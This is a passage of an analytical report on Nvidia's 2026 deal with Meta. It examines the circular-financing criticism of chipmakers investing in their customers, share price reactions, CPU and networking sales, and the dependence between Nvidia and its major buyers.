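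Su's answer is right about the incentives but doesn't really rebut Arya. AMD is trying to win business from a stronger competitor, and a customer that takes the risk of switching can demand something in return. AMD had given OpenAI almost the same terms in October 2025. If both customers earn all the shares they were offered, AMD will have given up around 20% of the company for 12 gigawatts of orders.

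The warrant could also distort Meta's choices. Suppose AMD's shares are close to $600 and Meta has bought five of the six gigawatts. If the warrant's shares are spread evenly over the six gigawatts, buying the last one would earn Meta about 27 million shares, worth $16 billion. Meta might then buy AMD's GPUs even if Nvidia's were better for the job. Investors would see another gigawatt of AMD sales and could easily overestimate how much Meta wanted the chips themselves.

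Nvidia's deal has no known equivalent of AMD's one-cent warrant. Tom's Hardware wrote in February that Nvidia "is not offering up equity for orders", and Nvidia's October investment didn't change that, because Nvidia is paying cash for Meta shares of equal value. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) draws the same contrast between AMD's warrant and chipmakers' purchases of Meta stock at the public price. The newsletter argues more broadly that AI suppliers use stock, warrants and credit to lower their prices without changing the invoice price. That describes the AMD warrant well, but a purchase at $625 a share gives Meta no discount.

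### The circular financing objection

Critics of the AI industry's finances often describe a loop in which a chipmaker invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports the sale as revenue, its share price rises, and it can afford to invest in more customers. In the extreme case, the chipmaker has paid for its own sales, and the revenue is weak evidence that anyone else wants the chips.

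Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, made a careful version of this argument about Meta's share sale in MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026). Coombs said investors need to know how much revenue comes from "independent customer demand" and how much comes from spending supported by companies in the same ecosystem. But Coombs also thought the sale looked like a reasonable way for Meta to pay for its investments.

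For Meta, the answer is fairly clear from the table, which compares Nvidia's $3 billion with several larger figures, using estimates from earlier sections.

| Compared with | Nvidia's $3 billion equals |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's 2026 capital expenditure, about $140 billion | 2.1% |
| Meta's likely 2026 spending on Nvidia products, $40 billion to $67 billion | 4.5% to 7.5% |
| Racks for two million GPUs, at the starting estimate of $164 billion | 1.8% |
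| Meta's cash from operations, $97 billion in nine months | About 8 days' worth |
| Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, $115.8 billion | 2.6% |

The full $5 billion from the three chipmakers would be only 3.6% of Meta's capital expenditure for the year. At Morgan Stanley's prices, $3 billion would buy about 54,000 GB300 GPUs or 28,000 Rubins, a small fraction of the millions of chips in the deal.

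The size of the investment may still overstate its effect, because the real test is what Meta would have bought without it:

share of sales that the supplier created = purchases that depended on the supplier's money ÷ all purchases from that supplier

The share of Meta's orders that depended on Nvidia's investment is probably close to zero. It would be at most 7.5% even if every dollar of Nvidia's $3 billion led to an extra dollar of orders in 2026. Investors had asked to buy about $125 billion of common stock, and Meta had only $25 billion to sell. Some of them probably asked for more than they wanted because they expected to receive only part of it, but other buyers would almost certainly still have taken Nvidia's portion at about the same price.

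The chipmakers' interest could still have improved the offering price a little, because other investors may have found the sale more attractive if three well-informed companies planned to take part. Meta disclosed that interest before it set the price, and $5 billion was 22% of the common stock it was then offering. But Meta had other ways to raise money, including borrowing, which its high credit rating made easier.

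Another criticism is that investing in customers magnifies Nvidia's losses if AI spending falls. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, called the company "double exposed" because its chip sales and the value of its investments would drop together (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). In Meta's case, the risk to Nvidia's investment is much smaller than the risk to its chip sales. Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion on its investment if Meta's shares lost half their value, but it could lose $20 billion to $33 billion of revenue a year if Meta halved its spending on Nvidia products.

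### The companies' reasons

Nvidia mentioned the $3 billion investment in a single sentence of its announcement, after the plans for Muse and new hardware. The companies said the announcement as a whole reinforced a "strong long-term partnership". In his statement, Huang discussed AI agents and didn't mention the shares. Neither company disclosed any link between the investment and the size of Meta's orders.

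Meta says it is selling the shares to fund "AI infrastructure and personal superintelligence", its term for very capable AI that helps individual people. It argues that these investments are "already generating tangible returns" through engagement and advertising. The formal wording is broader, allowing Meta to use the money from the preferred stock for "general corporate purposes". These could include legal bills as well as chips, so nobody will be able to trace the proceeds to particular purchases.

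Outside analysts mostly attribute the chipmakers' interest to their need for Meta to keep buying chips. Ryan Lee of Direxion, an exchange-traded fund provider, told MarketWatch that their support was "not surprising" for this reason. He added that capital is becoming scarce for the biggest AI companies, which now compete for funding as well as chips. Bob Lang of Explosive Options, an options-trading service, said the chipmakers have a "vested interest" in helping their largest customers raise money.

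Helping customers raise money is a plausible general motive, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia would help Meta, whose share sale drew five times as many orders as it needed. Nvidia's relationship with Meta may be a better explanation. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom compete for Meta's orders, and once one of them had agreed to invest, the others may not have wanted to be left out. Nvidia and AMD each announced their investment alongside news about their hardware at Meta. The shares are also easy to sell, so Nvidia risks little by holding them.

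### Customers with less cash

The objection is much stronger for some of Nvidia's other investments. In the nine months that ended on October 25, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier and almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares. The $58.1 billion doesn't include the $3 billion Meta investment, which came later and would have added only about 5%.

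Nvidia has said its investments focus on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't have an advertising business like Meta's to pay for their computing. Kisner said Nvidia could afford the spending, but that a cynic might conclude it was "just generating their own demand".

To see why the customer's own resources matter, suppose a young cloud company has $500 million and wants $5 billion of Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia invests $1 billion and guarantees a loan for the other $3.5 billion, promising to repay the lender if the company can't. Without Nvidia's help, the company could have bought only a tenth as much, so by the formula above Nvidia created 90% of the sale.

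Nvidia has made commitments of both kinds. It reported $32 billion of future commitments to "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. Its credit guarantees came to $118 billion, about as much as its revenue for the quarter. Of those guarantees, $105 billion supports a single data center project in Ohio, PORTS-Pike, which will house Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia's guarantees cost it little while customers pay their bills, but they are a more serious form of double exposure than its Meta shares. If demand for AI computing fell, data centers might struggle to pay their debts just as Nvidia's sales were dropping. Nvidia could lose at most $3 billion on its Meta investment, while its guarantees total almost 40 times that amount.

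Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, defended the company's approach on its November earnings call. She said some suppliers "are working feverishly to build more" and may need capital, and called helping them "a very great use" of Nvidia's money. This is a good reason to fund a supplier whose capacity limits Nvidia's deliveries. She also said that before Nvidia helps a customer finance a data center, it looks closely at the customer's strength and plans, which takes "a lot of work".

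Careful selection reduces the risk that a particular customer fails, but Coombs asked how much of Nvidia's revenue would exist without its support, and neither careful selection nor Nvidia's total revenue shows that. Meta's purchases are among the easier ones to judge, because its operations brought in $97 billion of cash in nine months, more than Nvidia is likely to receive from it in the whole year.

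## What did the deal change for Nvidia and its competitors?

Through the deal, Nvidia kept one of its largest customers and gained a prominent buyer for standalone CPUs. The deal's effect on Nvidia's sales is hard to detect, because nearly all of Nvidia's big customers bought more in 2026. Competitors lost less than investors first feared, since AMD and Broadcom both signed large agreements with Meta within two months.

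### How share prices moved

Nvidia and Meta announced the deal late on Tuesday, February 17. The US stock market closes at 4 p.m. in New York, and an updated Bloomberg report was timestamped 6:28 p.m. Nvidia's shares closed up 1.20% at $184.97 that day and gained another 1.51% overnight, to $187.77, according to Parameter. The first gain therefore probably came before the news, and only the overnight gain could be a reaction to it.

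Shares of Arista, which sells network switches to Meta, fell 3.2% in after-hours trading. AMD's shares fell about 4% at first but rose a week later when it announced its own deal with Meta.

Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so the overnight gain of $2.80 a share added about $68 billion to its market value, but the shares had moved almost as much earlier the same day. After-hours trading also involves fewer buyers and sellers, so a modest number of orders can move a price. AI shares were generally weak in early 2026, and a change in investors' mood about the sector can easily move any one of them by a percent or two.

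Share prices also respond only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. Meta had already forecast up to $135 billion of capital expenditure for the year, and investors must have assumed that a good portion would go to Nvidia. A small gain could therefore mean that the deal was unimportant, or important but expected.

AMD's shares fell, apparently because investors took Nvidia's gain as AMD's loss. That reaction was misleading, because AMD and Meta must have been close to finishing their own agreement. Arista's fall is also a little odd, because Nvidia had already announced in October 2025 that Meta would use Nvidia's Ethernet switches. Perhaps investors read the broader wording in February as a sign of bigger orders.

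### What keeping Meta was worth

Investors had worried that Nvidia might lose Meta's business since November 2025, when The Information reported that Meta was considering Google's TPUs. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's shares fell 4% after reports of the talks, much more than they rose in February. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Reuters that Nvidia probably publicized the deal to show that it had kept a large business with Meta and was making progress with its CPUs.

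As the investors expected, Meta was using TPUs by October 2026, but it had not left Nvidia. The more realistic risk for Nvidia is that Meta keeps buying its GPUs but gives other suppliers a larger share of each year's growth.

In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, Nvidia put its revenue opportunity at about $25 billion per gigawatt for Grace Blackwell systems and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Two million GPUs need roughly 3.6 to 5 gigawatts, so they could bring Nvidia between $90 billion and $200 billion. The Vera Rubin figure assumes that a customer also buys Nvidia's CPUs, networking equipment and a specialized inference chip, so Meta would pay Nvidia less if it used Broadcom's switches in some of its clusters.

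But Nvidia wouldn't necessarily have lost that much without Meta, because it can't make enough chips to meet demand. In August, customers' forecasts suggested that its sales could double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but Nvidia expected to have enough supplies to grow by only about 70%. If sales in fiscal 2027 are 100, customers wanted 200 and Nvidia could deliver 170. Meta accounts for an estimated 9% to 15% of sales, so if its orders doubled too, they would make up 18 to 30 of the 200, and Nvidia could have lost all of them and still sold everything it could make.

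This calculation assumes the forecasts are accurate, but customers tend to ask for more than they need when they expect a shortage. Nvidia has also found more supply since, and it raised its growth forecast to about 75% in November (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Still, keeping Meta as a customer is probably worth most to Nvidia after the shortage ends, when it will have to compete harder for orders.

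Meta's commitment looks less exceptional than it did in February. In August, Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would deploy another two million GPUs over the eight quarters to July 2028. Like Meta, Amazon designs its own AI chips. Unlike Meta's deal, Amazon's has a stated number of GPUs and an end date.

### CPU sales since February

CoreWeave was the first customer Nvidia named for standalone CPUs, in January 2026, but Meta was a much bigger company and planned to use them for ordinary software as well as AI.

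More buyers have followed. In August, Nvidia was shipping Vera CPUs to Oracle's cloud and SpaceXAI and was about to start shipping them to AWS. In its November results, which TechPowerUp republished, Nvidia added CoreWeave, Meta, Nebius, Nscale, OpenAI and Verda to the companies "building with" Vera. This is slightly stronger evidence that Meta uses Vera than the plans announced in October, but Nvidia gave no quantities and didn't say which of these companies use Vera without GPUs.

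Nvidia said in August that its Grace CPU had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months, roughly 2% of the company's sales. It didn't separate sales of standalone CPUs from sales of those inside GPU racks, and a rough calculation suggests that racks could account for all of it. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera CPU costs $5,000. At that price, $5 billion would buy one million CPUs, the number in racks with two million Blackwell GPUs. Those racks would cost about $111 billion at the bank's prices, slightly more than Nvidia's data center division now sells in a quarter.

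Nvidia also reported demand for about $20 billion of server CPUs "in total", but gave no time period. It expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Nvidia will again sell many of these CPUs inside GPU racks, so neither figure measures standalone sales.

Meta's purchases of standalone CPUs probably add little to Nvidia's revenue. If Meta bought 100,000 Grace CPUs at $5,000 each, Nvidia would receive $500 million, about 0.1% of its yearly revenue at the October pace. Meta is likely more valuable to Nvidia's CPU business as an example for other buyers.

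In July, Liang wrote in *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test* (2026) that Nvidia needed cloud providers to adopt Vera on a large scale before it could challenge Intel and AMD. In a companion article, *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD* (2026), Liang added that Vera also competes with the CPUs that Amazon and Google design for themselves. Amazon's order a month later was therefore a notable success for Nvidia, because AWS agreed to take some Vera CPUs in standalone servers even though it already has its own Graviton CPUs.

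### What Intel and AMD lose

Intel and AMD may lose more sales to Nvidia's GPU racks than to its standalone CPUs. Meta's older H100 servers had two CPUs for every eight GPUs, and servers of that generation normally used x86 chips. Two million GPUs in such servers would need 500,000 CPUs from Intel or AMD. In Nvidia's standard racks, the same number of GPUs would come with one million Arm CPUs from Nvidia. Intel and AMD would lose those 500,000 sales even if Meta installed no Grace-only servers.

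This also makes statistics on server CPU market share hard to interpret. If they include the CPUs in GPU racks, Arm's share rises whenever Nvidia sells a rack, even if no company has moved its databases or websites off x86. x86 makers can also lose share while their sales grow. Suppose they sell 100 CPUs and have the whole market. If they later sell 110 while Arm suppliers sell 20, their sales rise 10% but their share drops to about 85%. AI agents could have this effect by increasing demand for every kind of CPU.

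Meta still plans to buy x86 CPUs from AMD. Intel has no comparable new agreement with Meta, so it seems more exposed than AMD.

Ordinary companies will be slower to switch to Arm processors. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*, reported on December 2 that Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo would offer standard GPU servers with Vera CPUs in the first half of 2027. C.R. Howdyshell, who runs Advizex, a firm that installs Nvidia systems, told Martin that many businesses are new to Arm and comfortable with x86. They set technical standards and keep to them until they trust an alternative. Meta had as many as 1,000 people working on its move to Arm, so its example may not persuade companies that have far fewer people for the work.

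### Ethernet sales

Nvidia's networking business was growing quickly before the deal. It brought in $8.19 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, up 162% from a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. That was 16% of data center revenue.

In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia's networking revenue rose 18% from the previous quarter, the same rate as its data center revenue as a whole. The simplest explanation is that customers buy networking equipment along with their GPUs, in fairly steady proportions. There is little sign that Nvidia won many extra networking orders that quarter from customers who use other companies' AI chips.

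Nvidia's revenue from Spectrum-X, its Ethernet networking platform, was 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier, while its total revenue slightly more than doubled. Some of the Spectrum-X increase may have come from customers who chose it over Nvidia's own InfiniBand, which wouldn't hurt Arista or Broadcom. Nvidia didn't disclose Spectrum-X revenue in dollars or how much of it came from Meta.

The deal threatens Arista fairly directly, because Meta is one of its largest customers and can now buy switches with Nvidia's chips from another manufacturer. But Arista's shares fell only 3.2% after hours, which suggests that investors expected it to lose only part of this business. If Meta accounted for 15% of Arista's value, a 3.2% fall would match the loss of about a fifth of Meta's orders. Meta has also built one of its main AI network designs around Arista's switches.

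Broadcom is better protected, because it works on Meta's MTIA chips as well as its switches. Meta could therefore buy more from both Nvidia and Broadcom in the same year.

### Dependence in both directions

Nvidia relies heavily on data center customers, which provided 93% of its revenue in the October quarter. Blackwood (2026) concluded in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that demand for AI infrastructure now largely determines the company's results. The table compares several measures of concentration, including the estimates for Meta from earlier sections.

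| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Data centers' share of Nvidia's revenue, October 2026 quarter | 93% |
| Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue, July 2026 quarter | 55% |
| Three largest direct customers' share of Nvidia's revenue, first half of fiscal 2027 | 44% |
| Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue | 9% to 15% |
| Nvidia's share of Meta's capital expenditure | 29% to 48% |

The companies with the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, bought $49 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the July quarter, 13% more than in the previous quarter. Smaller cloud companies, governments and other businesses bought $40 billion, up 25%. Nvidia argues that this second group is a more secure market because most of these customers have no interest in designing their own chips.

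The two groups aren't fully independent, though. Nvidia acknowledged that part of the second group's growth came from hyperscalers renting extra capacity from smaller clouds. Meta rents from CoreWeave and Nebius, so if it cut its spending, Nvidia could lose sales in both groups.

The split also helps check the estimates of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue. If Meta accounted for 9% of total revenue in the July quarter, it bought $8.7 billion of products, or 18% of hyperscale sales. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and Meta's $140 billion is also about 18% of that, which gives some support to the 9% estimate. If Meta accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue, it would account for 29% of hyperscale sales, which is possible if Amazon and Google spend more of their budgets on their own chips.

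Meta seems to need Nvidia more than Nvidia needs Meta, at least during the shortage. In August, Nvidia told investors that it would raise prices from the start of fiscal 2028, mainly because of memory costs. It still expects its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after production costs, to drop from about 75% to 72% or 73%, so it plans to bear part of the extra cost and pass the rest on to customers. Meta's alternatives, AMD, Google and Broadcom, may protect it from some of the increase, but they haven't stopped Nvidia from raising prices in general.

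On the same call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Jensen Huang about funding AI companies that were designing rival chips. Huang replied that many such chips only do inference for one cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's hardware in any cloud and for every stage of AI work. This is a good argument for a company that rents computing power around the world, but a weaker one for Meta, whose recommendation models can provide enough work for a specialized chip.

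Nvidia's position would be much worse if several large customers cut back together. By October, according to Shilov, its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, more than a year of revenue at its current pace. Nvidia could probably find other buyers for Meta's chips if only Meta left, but it would have trouble if Microsoft and Amazon were also postponing orders.

### The fall in chip shares in October and November 2026

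Chip shares fell sharply in October and November 2026. On November 17, Nvidia was trading at its cheapest valuation in 13 years, according to Brian Sozzi of Yahoo Finance, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's First Earnings Call Without Jensen Huang* (2026).

A low valuation isn't the same as a low share price. Investors often measure it with the price-earnings ratio:

price-earnings ratio = share price ÷ yearly earnings per share

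When Nvidia announced the Meta deal, its latest quarterly earnings were $1.30 a share, or $5.20 a year at that rate. Its share price of $184.97 was therefore about 36 times earnings. By early November, quarterly earnings had risen to $2.46 a share, which would have lowered this price-to-earnings ratio to about 19 even if the share price had not changed. Analysts often use forecast earnings instead, but that ratio also falls when forecasts rise faster than the price.

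A low ratio usually means investors doubt that a company's profits will last. Nvidia expects capital expenditure by the five largest hyperscalers to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026. If the hyperscalers spend much less than that, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Arista would probably all suffer, whichever of them had won Meta's latest order. Meta's negative free cash flow and S&P's warning about its credit rating give investors some reason for doubt.

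Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on November 12. Board chair Harvey Jones attributed it to the disclosure of personal behavior that broke the company's code of conduct. Kerravala thought the November results call made a convincing case that Nvidia could carry out its existing plans without Huang, but left open who would set its direction after that.

There is no good reason to blame the February deal for the fall. It was eight months old by then, and Nvidia and Meta expanded it during the decline.
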